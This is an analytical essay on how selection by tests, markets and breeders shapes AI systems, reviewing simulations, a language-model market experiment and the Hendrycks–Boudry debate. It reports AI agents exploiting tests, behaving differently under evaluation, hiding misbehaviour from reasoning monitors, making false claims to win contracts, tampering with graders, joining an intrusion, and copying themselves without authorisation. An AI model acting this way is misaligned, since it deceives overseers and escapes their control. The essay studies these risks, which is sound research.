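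A model's success rate depends on how the evaluator counts exploits. For example, a model might solve 50 of 100 tasks properly, pass 20 by exploiting the test and fail 30. Its success rate is 70% if the exploits count as successes and 50% if they count as failures. If the evaluator leaves out the 20 exploited tasks, it is 50/80, or 62.5%. None of these figures measures how many of those 20 tasks the model could have solved properly. A developer has to decide which figure to use before comparing the model with a rival that cheats less.

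### A simulation of selection by alignment tests

Developers also test models for alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) asked what happens to a population when such tests determine which models have successors. The simulated models are collections of "beliefs" rather than language models. Each belief has two numbers, a value for its real effect on the world and an alignment signal for its effect on the test score. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its value is negative and its signal is positive, so the term does not imply any intention.

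The correlation *ρ* between value and signal represents how well the evaluator can recognise good beliefs. In the simplest version both numbers follow normal distributions, and the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(*ρ*) / (2π)

This gives 25% when the signal has no relation to value, about 17% when *ρ* is 0.5, 10% when *ρ* is 0.8, and zero only when *ρ* is 1.

Each test question activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's score *F* is based on the average signal of those beliefs. A model's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to e^(*βF*), where *β* is the strength of selection. A model that scores 0.1 higher than another is about 1.1 times as likely to reproduce if *β* is 1, and about 4.5 times as likely if *β* is 15. In the simpler versions, children inherit their parents' beliefs exactly. With mutation, the program occasionally replaces an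 inherited belief with another from the common pool. Eicher compares inheritance to building on an earlier model, and mutation to further training or a change of data.

Without mutation, the evaluator's accuracy (*ρ*) affected the final share of deceptive beliefs far more than the strength of selection (*β*) did. The share averaged 35% when *ρ* was 0 and fell to zero when *ρ* was 1. Changing *β* left the share between 19% and 21% and mainly affected how quickly the population settled, because stronger selection could only pick out the best scorers among the original models sooner.

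Eicher then drew beliefs from three clusters. Benign beliefs had high value and a high signal, neutral beliefs were low on both, and deceptive beliefs had negative value and a high signal. When 10% of the pool came from the deceptive cluster, 32% of the final population counted as deceptive, which here meant any belief with negative value and a positive signal. Some beliefs from the neutral cluster meet that definition from the beginning, so the two percentages can't be compared directly.

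Mutation gave selection new variants to act on, and with *β* at 15 it raised the average final score from 0.70 to 0.96. The models' real value did not improve, and was slightly lower under strong selection (−0.083) than under weak selection (−0.058). This is largely because the design gave the benign and deceptive clusters the same average signal, so the test could favour both over neutral beliefs but could not distinguish between them.

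The last experiments changed the test or the evaluator during the run. Replacing questions to target common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself, and real value fell. Raising *ρ* reduced deception but lowered test scores. Combining both changes with mutation increased real value and reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by about nine percentage points, while test scores stayed about the same. Eicher's conclusion lists fitness among the significant improvements, but the reported change in fitness was −0.006, with an adjusted *p* of 0.554.

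The simulation makes it plausible that repeated selection on an imperfect test can preserve harmful traits. It cannot show how often this happens in AI development, because Eicher chose the correlation and the clusters instead of measuring them in real models. Eicher acknowledges that it also does not separate the effects of the combined changes, since it did not test them in pairs. Eicher also improved the evaluator simply by raising *ρ*, which is the hard part for a real developer.

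### Models that recognise tests

Language models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested. This resembles the case of Ofria's organisms, which replicated more slowly when they received his test inputs. In both cases, behaviour during the test may differ from behaviour elsewhere, and a selector that sees only the test cannot detect the difference.

Ofria's organisms came to behave differently in tests through many generations of selection. A language model, however, can learn what tests look like from its training data, without any selection among models. Even if it recognises a test, it may not behave differently.

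Eicher treats the spread of models' ability to recognise tests as a sign that appearing aligned has evolutionary value. To establish that, researchers would have to show that this ability raises models' scores, that developers keep those models because of their scores, and that their successors inherit the ability. The simulation does not address this, because the beliefs in it have the same effects inside and outside the test. Ofria eventually solved his problem by measuring replication in the population itself. The nearest equivalent for a developer is to monitor how a model behaves after its release.

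## Markets as selectors, and an experiment with language-model agents

Once a model is on sale, its developer also finds out whether customers will pay for it. A company may withdraw a product that loses money even if it scored well on benchmarks, and rivals tend to copy products that make a profit. Economists described markets as a form of selection decades before companies began selling language models.

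### How profit selects firms

Textbook economics usually assumes that firms maximise profits. Armen Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, objected that this assumption gives a manager no guidance when the future is uncertain. Each decision has a range of possible outcomes, and the ranges overlap, so nobody can tell in advance which decision will earn the most. Yet firms that make profits survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever their owners intended or understood. A firm can therefore survive without finding the best possible method, as long as it does better than its actual competitors.

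Alchian imagines travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the travellers on it are still moving. An economist who knew where the petrol was could have predicted this without knowing anything about the travellers' plans. If the petrol moved to another road, the traffic would move too, without any traveller changing course.

He applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose wages rise and every employer truthfully reports that they have not adjusted their workforce. Firms that already used less labour relative to capital now have lower costs than their rivals, so they are more likely to survive, and the average firm ends up using less labour even though no individual firm has changed.

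Alchian compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. He expected real firms to copy whatever seemed to have worked for others, rather than act at random. He also warned that survival can be a matter of luck. In an example he took from the mathematician Émile Borel, a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing.

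Milton Friedman used natural selection to defend the textbook assumption that firms maximise profits, arguing that competition would leave firms that behaved as if they did. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter (2016) recalls testing this argument with simple models in his doctoral research and finding that its conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. For example, a profitable practice can spread only if the firm keeps using it and either the firm grows or others copy the practice.

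Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, therefore gave their simulated firms relatively stable habits. The firms follow decision rules and search for better ones instead of calculating the most profitable course, and the most profitable firms tend to drive the others out of business. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, compares such routines to genes, except that routines operate inside organisations people have designed. He extends the idea to AI agents within firms, treating these agents as selected for predictive accuracy and profit. An experiment from October 2026 shows that these two criteria can conflict.

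### Twenty agents and two payment rules

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues gave 20 language-model agents the same arithmetic question in each of 25 rounds. A typical question was (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). Every agent used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking off, and the agents differed only in their system prompts. Each run began with 20 variations on one short prompt, which told the model that it worked for an arithmetic-answering service and should submit a number.

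Each agent started with 1,000 units of an artificial currency and received 100 units for every answer it submitted, right or wrong. The rest of the payment rule depended on the market:

- In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and the agent could write as much as it liked for free.
- In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for every token it wrote. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a language model produces one at a time.

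Suppose an agent writes 310 tokens, about the average in the first round, and gets the answer wrong. Its balance changes as follows:

| | Accuracy market | Token market |
|---|---|---|
| Balance before the round | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Payment for an answer | +100 | +100 |
| Fine for the error | −500 | 0 |
| Charge for 310 tokens | 0 | −310 |
| Balance after the round | 600 | 790 |

With a correct answer, the agent would have 1,100 units in the accuracy market and still 790 in the token market.

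An agent that answers correctly with probability *a* gains an average of 100 − 500(1 − *a*) units per round in the accuracy market, so it needs to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the token market it breaks even at 100 tokens per answer. At the start, the average agent was right 37% of the time, which meant losing 215 units per round in the accuracy market, and wrote 309 tokens per answer, which meant losing 209 in the token market. The average starting loss was therefore about the same in both markets.

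The software removed any agent whose balance fell below zero. To replace it, the software picked a parent at random from the five surviving agents with the highest profit per round played and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the parent's prompt "with variation". The new agent received the rewritten prompt and 1,000 units.

The researchers gave the agents no information about the payments or the risk of bankruptcy, no feedback, and no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts wasn't given the rules either, only the parent's prompt and an instruction to vary it.

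Rewriting might change the agents' behaviour even without selection, for instance if the model tended to make prompts longer. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore added a neutral condition with no payments or bankruptcies. In each round, the software removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen parents.

### What evolved in each market

The researchers ran each condition ten times, using the same ten sets of questions. They treated each run as one observation, because agents in the same run are related and their results are not independent. The table gives the averages, with *p*-values adjusted for the 12 tests in the paper:

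| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Adjusted *p* | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 0.016 | 312 → 443 | 0.016 |
| Token market | 37% → 10% | 0.020 | 309 → 160 | 0.016 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 0.117 | 310 → 383 | 0.129 |

The prompts that evolved in the accuracy market instructed the model to work step by step and check its calculations, while those in the token market instructed it to be a "silent calculator" and to show no reasoning.

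Accuracy and token use rose in the neutral condition, as they did in the accuracy market. Neither rise was statistically significant after the adjustment, though the rise in accuracy had a *p*-value of 0.039 before it. Rewriting may therefore have improved the prompts somewhat without any selection. Final accuracy was still significantly higher in the accuracy market than in the neutral condition (*p* = 0.041), so selection made a difference. Token use did not differ significantly between the two, and Pilgrim and colleagues do not attribute its increase to selection.

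The comparison between the accuracy market and the neutral condition probably understates how much selection improved accuracy. The neutral condition replaced two agents per round and the accuracy market only 0.74 on average, so the neutral prompts were rewritten more and would have benefited more if rewriting itself improved accuracy. Any such benefit would have worked against the decline in accuracy in the token market, where final accuracy was 10%, compared with 67% in the neutral condition (*p* = 0.005).

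The family trees also show how strongly the token market selected. By the last round, an average of 6.7 of the 20 founding agents had descendants in the neutral condition, compared with 5.1 in the accuracy market and 1.3 in the token market. In eight of the ten token runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder. The token market replaced agents at almost the same rate as the neutral condition (1.99 per round), so faster turnover doesn't explain the difference.

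Even at the end, the average agent in the token market was losing money. At 160 tokens per answer, it lost 60 units per round, enough to use up its starting balance in 17 rounds. Alchian's firms must eventually make a profit to survive, but an agent in this experiment could be copied while losing money, as long as it ranked among the top five.

### Why accuracy collapsed

No rule in the token market depended on whether an answer was correct. Accuracy fell there because it was a trait correlated with token use. Language models multiply large numbers more reliably when they write out the intermediate steps, which uses more tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between average token use and average accuracy was 0.82. It was between 0.78 and 0.82 within each condition, including the neutral one, so selection did not create it.

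A simple equation shows how selection on one trait moves the other. Suppose an agent's accuracy is

accuracy = *k* + *b* × tokens + other influences

where *k* and *b* are constants. If selection changes average token use by Δ*T* and leaves the other influences alone, average accuracy changes by *b*Δ*T*. Accuracy stays where it is only if *b* is zero, meaning that the two traits are unrelated.

The results do not fit a single value of *b*. In the token market, accuracy fell by about 1.8 percentage points for every ten tokens saved, while in the accuracy market it rose by about 4.4 points for every ten tokens added. One likely reason is that accuracy started at 37% and could not fall below zero. Selection in the accuracy market also acted on accuracy directly, so it could favour prompts that made the model more accurate with the same number of tokens.

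Functional decay does not explain the collapse, because accuracy also went unrewarded in the neutral condition but did not fall there. The agents in the token market had not permanently lost the ability to answer correctly, since the language model never changed. Giving them prompts from the accuracy market would presumably have restored most of the correct answers. The closest parallel in Avida is a mutation that improves a rewarded function and breaks an unrewarded one.

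The experiment also rules out deliberate gaming, because no agent knew that short answers paid better. The Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't rule it out as clearly, because the model that removed the markers had read a description of the problem. In this experiment, a prompt that kept agents from showing their working spread only because agents with that prompt stayed solvent for longer and ranked higher.

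Pilgrim and colleagues also distinguish their result from reward hacking on the grounds that they did not specify a reward function. This reason is less convincing, because they specified exactly what each agent would earn, and programs can exploit a score without knowing that it exists, as Sims's falling creatures did. If the owner of a real arithmetic service had written the token rule to get good answers cheaply, the collapse would have been a case of Goodhart's law. But the researchers chose the task because they already knew that accuracy and token use were connected, and they wanted to show what selection would do with that connection.

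The experiment therefore demonstrates a mechanism well but gives little indication of how often it operates. The researchers used a single model and adjusted the population size, number of rounds and rewriting instruction after a pilot. In other settings, the correlations between traits may be weaker, or people may not discover them until selection has already changed something important.

### Agents that rewrote their own instructions

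Agents can also change under competition without any selection among them. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents bid for a contract. Each had accurate information about its capabilities and limitations, but the client, also a language model, received only the bidders' claims. After a contest, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its instructions. The revised agents won more contracts and generally made more false claims.

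Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges as an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that rare alternatives cannot displace once most of a population uses it. Their experiment doesn't test this, because it had no population in which a few honest agents could spread among dishonest ones, and each agent revised its instructions only once. False claims were also common before the agents revised their instructions, so revising them strengthened an existing tendency. Agents instructed to improve by being honest could also win often, although their methods carried over less reliably to unfamiliar contracts.

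In Ying and colleagues' experiment, each agent changed its own behaviour and none left copies, so the process was closer to learning than to selection. El and Zou's training for the approval of simulated audiences likewise changed a model instead of a population. In the token market, no agent changed its prompt, and the population changed through replacement. This difference calls for different safeguards. An agent that rewrites its instructions after losing a contract may leave a record of its reasoning, and Ying and colleagues examined such records for signs of intent. The agents in the token market made no plans that could be recorded, so a person could detect the change only by comparing successive prompts or checking the answers.

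In both experiments the customers were unusually easy to satisfy. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation may miss the long-term effects of reputation. A client who remembered which bidders had failed to deliver could avoid them next time.

### Who made the copies and who set the prices

When Pilgrim and colleagues compare their experiment with earlier work, they write that "selection emerges from market dynamics" rather than from a specified fitness function, but in discussing its limitations they call it "akin to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function".

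The comparison with an evolutionary algorithm is more accurate. The agents only answered questions, while the experimenters' software removed the bankrupt ones, chose the parents and had a language model write the new prompts. The researchers also set every price and allowed only the five most profitable agents to become parents. The software calculated each agent's profit per round and used it to decide which prompts to copy, so the agents' fitness was imposed. This way of choosing parents is a form of what genetic algorithm research calls truncation, since the agent in sixth place had no chance of leaving a copy, however close its profit was to that of the fifth.

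The researchers also deliberately left out ordinary market dynamics, so that strategy and collusion could not explain the results. The agents didn't trade, negotiate or set prices, and no buyer used their answers. They affected each other only through the ranking and the limited number of places.

The claim that selection emerged from the market has some basis, because nobody specified what a successful prompt should contain or asked for wrong answers. But most evolutionary algorithms also produce traits that nobody specified or asked for. An imposed criterion can produce an unforeseen trait, and in this case the researchers had largely foreseen the trait.

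The markets also differed in what the software could detect. In the accuracy market, it compared each answer with the correct result before updating the balance. In the token market, only the number of tokens affected the balance, so efficient work and guessing had the same effect if the answers were equally long. The software never selected on the content of the prompts in either market. Anyone could read them, though, and an attentive owner would have spotted the problem early from phrases such as "no reasoning".

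A real market divides these roles among more people. Many buyers decide separately what to pay for, sellers set prices in response to them and to each other, and no single party writes the selection criterion. Alchian had this kind of selection in mind. Yet the market acts on an AI model mainly through the company that sells or uses it. When a product loses money, employees can decide to revise its prompt, switch to another model or drop the product long before the company goes bankrupt, whereas an agent in the experiment kept the same prompt until the software removed it. Pilgrim and colleagues intend their replacement rule to represent agents, or the people they work for, trying different prompts, abandoning the failures and copying the successes. If people do the copying, they can also check whether the answers are good.

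Buyers can check too. In the token market, an agent that was wrong nine times out of ten still received 100 units for every answer, as though its customers never noticed and never left. A small calculation shows how much checking would have been enough to reverse the outcome. Take two types of agent with the final averages of the two markets, one that writes 443 tokens and is right 94% of the time, and one that writes 160 tokens and is right 10% of the time. Both pay one unit per token, and both pay a 500-unit fine for an error if the buyer detects it, which happens with probability *d*. Their expected costs per round are

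accurate agent: 443 + 0.06 × 500*d* = 443 + 30*d*

careless agent: 160 + 0.90 × 500*d* = 160 + 450*d*

The accurate agent has lower costs only if buyers catch more than about two-thirds of all errors (420*d* > 283). If tokens cost a tenth as much, catching 7% would be enough. The outcome therefore depends on the cost of working carefully relative to the cost of being caught in a mistake. The researchers suggest testing markets that price both accuracy and tokens but have not done so.

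Pilgrim and colleagues point out that most real AI systems limit token use or charge for it, so one might expect some pressure towards shorter answers. A company that pays for a model's output by the token saves money when answers are short, but the company selling that output earns more when they are long.

Pilgrim and colleagues expect poorly performing agents to be less successful where buyers verify the work, but they note that in some fields verification is impossible or nobody does it. Arithmetic is easy to check with a calculator, but a client who asks for legal advice or a summary of a long report may have no practical way to check the answer without redoing the work. A cheap, error-prone agent could survive much longer where work goes unchecked, because customers would have no reason to leave until they discovered its errors.

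## The dispute over whether AI is being bred or is evolving unsupervised

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition will produce AI systems that pursue their own survival at people's expense. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied that people control which AI systems reproduce, much as breeders control which dogs do. In 2026 Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry argued that this control is less secure than the comparison with dogs suggests.

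### From competition to selfish AI

In a set of slides, Hendrycks (2024) summarises the argument in three steps. Natural selection produces selfish behaviour. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. Future AI agents will therefore have selfish tendencies, which will erode human control and create catastrophic risks.

The first step rests on biology. An organism that protects itself and gathers resources usually leaves more offspring, while altruism evolves only in particular circumstances, such as when animals help relatives or return favours. Hendrycks doubts that these circumstances will hold between people and AI systems that surpass them in every respect.

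His paper supports the second step with Lewontin's principles. Boudry and Friederich summarise this argument in *The Selfish Machine?*, writing that there are many AI systems, that they differ in fitness, and that later systems inherit some features more often than others. New versions can also follow each other much faster than animal generations, so selection could change AI systems quickly.

Hendrycks expects competition to push companies and governments to adopt the most effective agents they can get, and he thinks those agents will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking. He also expects competition to push people to hand over more and more decisions to AI.

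Boudry and Friederich suggest that an AI agent would be selfish if its unconditional goals included its own continued existence, and perhaps its reproduction, whatever its designers wanted. But selection can produce selfish behaviour without selfish motives. In Tierra, natural selection produced parasites, programs that exploited others although they had no goals.

### Domestication as control over reproduction

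Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's principles. They object that a population also satisfies the principles when a person picks every parent, and that the outcome then depends on what that person wants. For example, breeders have often killed dogs that attacked people, or kept them from reproducing, so many breeds are meek and obedient.

Boudry and Friederich say that Hendrycks's argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. The first step is plausible only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses the parents for a purpose. The second step needs only Lewontin's minimal sense, which includes breeding. Hendrycks sets aside the distinction between blind selection and breeding in an appendix, on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction doesn't affect whether a population evolves,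 but say it greatly affects which traits evolve.

To describe the difference more precisely, they use a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. It places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" whose dimensions include how faithfully parents are copied and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. Some populations are paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution and others are marginal. Most computer viruses are marginal, for example, because they multiply without mutating. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development differs from the paradigm in several ways:

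| Feature | Paradigm case | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | Offspring inherit from one or two parents | Developers combine features of many systems, including their rivals' |
| Size of changes | Mostly small variations | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Source of variation | Undirected mutation and recombination | Engineers who can partly predict the effects of a change |
| Choice of survivors | Nobody plans it | Developers, customers and regulators have aims |

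They consider the last row the most important. Even if all the variation were random, an intelligent selector would change what evolved.

The other three rows do not make AI evolution any safer. In a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Steels calls its potential speed "deeply alarming", because AI systems can inherit acquired traits and improve by design instead of waiting for useful mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares AI borrowing features to bacteria acquiring antibiotic resistance by copying genes from unrelated lineages. A language model could perhaps work out which abilities it needs to survive, then find code that supplies them. Directed variation and borrowing make AI a less typical case of Darwinian evolution, but they could make it evolve faster.

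Biologists usually call a species domesticated if people decide which of its members breed. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich regard AI as domesticated because people decide which systems to develop, approve and release. They point out that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

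Domestication in this sense is a form of imposed fitness. Boudry and Friederich say that "domesticated" should not be equated with "safe". People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army might select AI systems for lethality.

### Whether competition undoes domestication

Hendrycks can reply that companies under pressure don't choose freely. A firm might prefer a cautious model but release a riskier one because its rivals would otherwise take its customers.

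Boudry and Friederich answer with examples from other technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, investigations revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear energy now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, although critics expected competition to erode safety standards. Boudry and Friederich conclude that competition need not make a technology more dangerous if customers, regulators and liability law reward safety.

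Much depends on that proviso. Plane crashes are widely reported, and passengers have an obvious reason to avoid an airline that has had several. But in the arithmetic market, the cheap and careless agents won because nobody penalised their errors. Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than reactors. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on known failures such as a loss of coolant, while AI has many more uses and can go wrong in more ways. Engineers understand reactors and aircraft far better than they understand large neural networks.

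They argue that neither difference gives selfish systems an advantage. This is a good reply to the claim that opacity makes selection blind. But Hendrycks's argument from competition requires only a correlation between being effective and being hard to control, not blind selection. If the agents that finish the most work also tend to resist interruption, companies that select for finished work will get more resistance, even if every company would prefer less. The history of aviation cannot show how strong that correlation is in AI.

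### What would happen if AI went feral

A domesticated animal goes feral when it escapes human control and breeds on its own. AI systems would go feral if they began to copy themselves without supervision. If the copies also varied and competed for computing time or money, selection would favor whatever helped them spread, and their fitness would be implicit.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be dangerous. They would expect many generations of such competition to produce AI systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off. They don't rule out a rogue actor setting up such a contest on purpose, or AI systems escaping by accident.

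Boudry and Friederich add that AI systems outside human control wouldn't necessarily evolve blindly. Highly intelligent systems might plan their own successors, as engineers do. People would still have lost control, but blind selection would not be the main concern. Boudry and Friederich assess how far natural selection explains the risks of AI, and they set aside other arguments that advanced AI might seek power.

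### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026), describes AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. Its breeder scenario corresponds to domestication, and its ecosystem scenario corresponds to feral AI. Tierra is one of its examples of the ecosystem scenario.

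Both sides agree on more than their tone suggests. According to Open Forum, Müller and his co-authors accept that AI is less likely to cause a catastrophe if people keep breeder-like control of it. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI would be dangerous without such control. The two sides disagree about how secure that control is and how close current systems are to escaping it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want human control over the reproduction of AI to be centralised, absolute and complete, according to the press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

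Boudry answered them in his essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and in a shorter commentary for the same journal. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded in July with *Reply to Boudry*, and Boudry continued the argument in *What Does AI Want?*

### Many breeders instead of one

Müller and his co-authors object that Boudry and Friederich assume central control over copying. This assumption fits open-weight models poorly. Their weights are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can copy and modify them, and hobbyists, companies and competitors all influence which versions spread. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and his co-authors write that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology".

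Boudry replies that domestication was rarely centralised, since thousands of medieval farmers shaped crops and dog breeds, often without a plan. He also argues that a variety of selectors makes AI systems less likely to all converge on one selfish type, just as dogs have diverged in many directions.

He is right that having many selectors does not make selection blind. A person who downloads a model decides to copy it, and that person has a reason. Fitness is still imposed, though by many people with different criteria. But convergence is the wrong test of safety, because one dangerous lineage may be enough to do harm. Suppose 1,000 people independently encounter a dangerous variant, and each has a 99.9% chance of rejecting it. The chance that at least one person keeps it is

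1 − 0.999^1000 = 0.63

Nearly all of these selectors are careful, yet the variant probably survives. A company that serves a model only from its own computers can withdraw every copy, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Once a model's weights are published, no single owner can do this. People still do the copying, but it is much harder for anyone to stop.

### Selection after release

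A developer may select for docility, but other selectors take over later. Müller and his co-authors point out that platforms may favour versions that keep people engaged or get past content filters, and that attackers favour versions that attack well. Markets may reward a company for releasing a model early instead of making it safe. These later stages of selection could bring back traits the developer had tried to remove.

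Boudry accepts that this may happen, but denies that it is blind evolution. He attributes the harm from cigarettes to the pursuit of profit by tobacco companies, which designed them to be addictive. He also objects to describing such products as selfish. Poodles are fluffy because people like fluffy dogs, and saying that the dogs' genes use fluffiness to manipulate people adds nothing to this simpler explanation.

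The cigarette comparison fits an attacker who deliberately improves a harmful model, but not a platform that promotes whichever version gets the most use without examining why. The platform's case resembles what Darwin called "unconscious selection", which Boudry and Friederich mention, where people favour certain animals without intending to change the breed. OpenAI's sycophantic update is similar, since the criterion was imposed but nobody intended the resulting trait. Whether a selector is human therefore matters less for safety than whether the selector notices what else is changing.

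The July 2026 reply is mainly about testing, deception and how soon AI might escape control. It does not return to the number of selectors or to selection after release.

### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and his co-authors consider the comparison with farm animals misleading for another reason. Breeders mostly selected for superficial traits, such as the colour of fur or the taste of milk, which did not affect whether people could control the animal. Developers select AI systems for cognitive capacity, and people can control other species because they have more of it.

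Boudry answers that ability doesn't bring a desire to escape. Programmers have improved chess computers for decades, and they now easily defeat the best human players but are no harder to control. He believes a drive for dominance would have to be programmed or evolve through thousands of generations of blind selection.

Each side chooses convenient examples. Breeders have selected dogs for behaviour as well as appearance, and tameness affects how easily they can be controlled. But a chess program's skill is useful only for chess and gives it no way to hide a fault from a tester or interfere with a computer, so chess programs aren't a good test of what happens as more general abilities improve. An agent that can write software and operate a computer has skills that would help it evade restrictions, whether or not it has any drive to use them.

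In their July reply, Müller and colleagues describe a trade-off between utility and controllability. If there is such a trade-off, controllability is a correlated trait, and selecting for usefulness reduces it unless developers also select for controllability. Boudry's evidence suggests that they do. He cites an argument that competition to release new models has created strong incentives to build better alignment tools, and that newer models score higher on alignment tests. These scores are encouraging if the tests measure the right thing, which is also disputed.

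### Tests that see only behaviour

Engineers can't yet predict most of what a large model will do from its parameters. Müller and colleagues therefore expect evaluation to be "phenotypic", meaning testers will judge an AI system by what it does, as a breeder judges a dog. Such tests are bad at finding rare catastrophic failures.

If a model passes 10,000 independent tests, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model used a million times a day could fail 300 times a day. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble real use.

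Boudry concedes that developers will probably have to judge AI systems by their surface features, and that this is risky, but he points out that breeders did the same for thousands of years without understanding genetics. In Boudry and Friederich's own example of how this can go wrong, breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by reactivating a dormant gene. Breeding continued because such accidents did limited damage. The comparison is reassuring only if AI failures would also do limited damage, and the two sides disagree about whether they would.

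A model might also behave well only because it is being tested. Müller and his co-authors argued in April that deceptive behaviour already prevents selectors from telling which systems are safe. Boudry regards most apparent deception as imitation. Language models learn from text by and about people, so a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would say. He also argues that developers retrain models that behave this way, which puts deception at a disadvantage.

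Boudry adds in his later essay that an animal's deception serves its survival or reproduction. For example, a moth with misleading wing patterns leaves more offspring because predators mistake it for something else. He sees no comparable feedback for a language model in use, because whether it deceives anyone doesn't affect its future copies.

That last claim is too strong. When developers build on the version with the best test results, a version can gain by producing misleading results. Retraining removes only the deception that developers detect. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite an experiment in which developers penalised misbehaviour that was visible in a model's written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the model learned to conceal the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. This happened through training, not selection among models, but it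 would equally mislead anyone who relied on the written reasoning.

Müller and colleagues respond that it matters little whether deception evolved or came from training. Either way, it could give an AI system leverage over people and so help it gain further abilities, including the ability to reproduce. This is reasonable as a statement about risk, but as an argument that AI is already evolving, it lacks the evidence Boudry and Friederich ask for, namely that deceptive systems have outcompeted honest ones over many generations.

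Lo and Zhao also mention a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents directed much of their activity at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in an intrusion into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. This is a reason not to assume that a test will stay separate from the systems it tests. It is not evidence of feral AI, however, because escaping human control for a time is different from reproducing outside it.

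### How much precaution the risk justifies

The July reply opens with the precautionary principle, which governments adopted for environmental policy in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Since the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society, Müller and colleagues want policy to address the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion.

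Boudry objects that caution can also cause harm. Opposition to nuclear power led countries to burn more fossil fuel, which caused tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. Several countries suspended a COVID vaccine over fears of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots. He accepts that a catastrophic and irreversible risk might justify an exception, but he doubts that expertise in machine learning is enough to judge whether AI systems will have drives like those of evolved animals.

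This disagreement affects policy less than one might expect. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, and a precautionary regulator would probably begin with the same ban.

### Whether selfishness is the danger

Both sides mostly discuss whether selection will make AI selfish. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a paper by Ramsey and Tao (2026) titled *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*.

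Selection can make AI agents harmful without making them selfish. In Pilgrim and colleagues' token market, selection made a population of agents wrong nine times out of ten, though none of the agents was pursuing its own survival. If such agents had been checking medicine doses, they could have done great harm. Showing that domestication prevents selfishness would therefore not rule out other harmful results of selection. Boudry and Friederich would probably not object, since they never claim that domesticated AI is safe, but the point makes their argument less reassuring.

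### From one copy to a population

Müller and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and in some cases without authorisation. They say this ability is not yet a result of evolution, but they believe it makes a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible.

Making a copy is much easier than sustaining a population. Suppose each running copy produces an average of *R* further working copies before someone removes it or its computing time runs out. If *R* is 0.8, a single copy leads to an expected total of

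1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

copies, including itself, and then the line dies out. Numbers can grow only if *R* is above 1, and even then chance often ends a line early. With an *R* of 1.1 and random variation in the number of successful copies (a Poisson distribution), a line that starts from one copy still has about an 82% chance of disappearing. A test in which a system copies itself once shows that *R* is above zero under the conditions of the test. It doesn't show what *R* would be on computers whose owners pay for the processing time and look for intruders.

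A self-sustaining population would also need heritable variation to evolve. AI systems that can edit their own instructions have an obvious source of variation, though many edits would make them worse at copying, as would careless copying of the model itself.

If AI systems wrote most of the code for their successors, they would influence how those successors vary and might choose changes that people didn't understand. They would control reproduction only if they could also decide which successor to run and obtain the computers to run it on. An AI system could therefore do nearly all the technical work in a company that still fits the breeder scenario. The danger is that people who no longer follow the work might approve whatever the system recommends.

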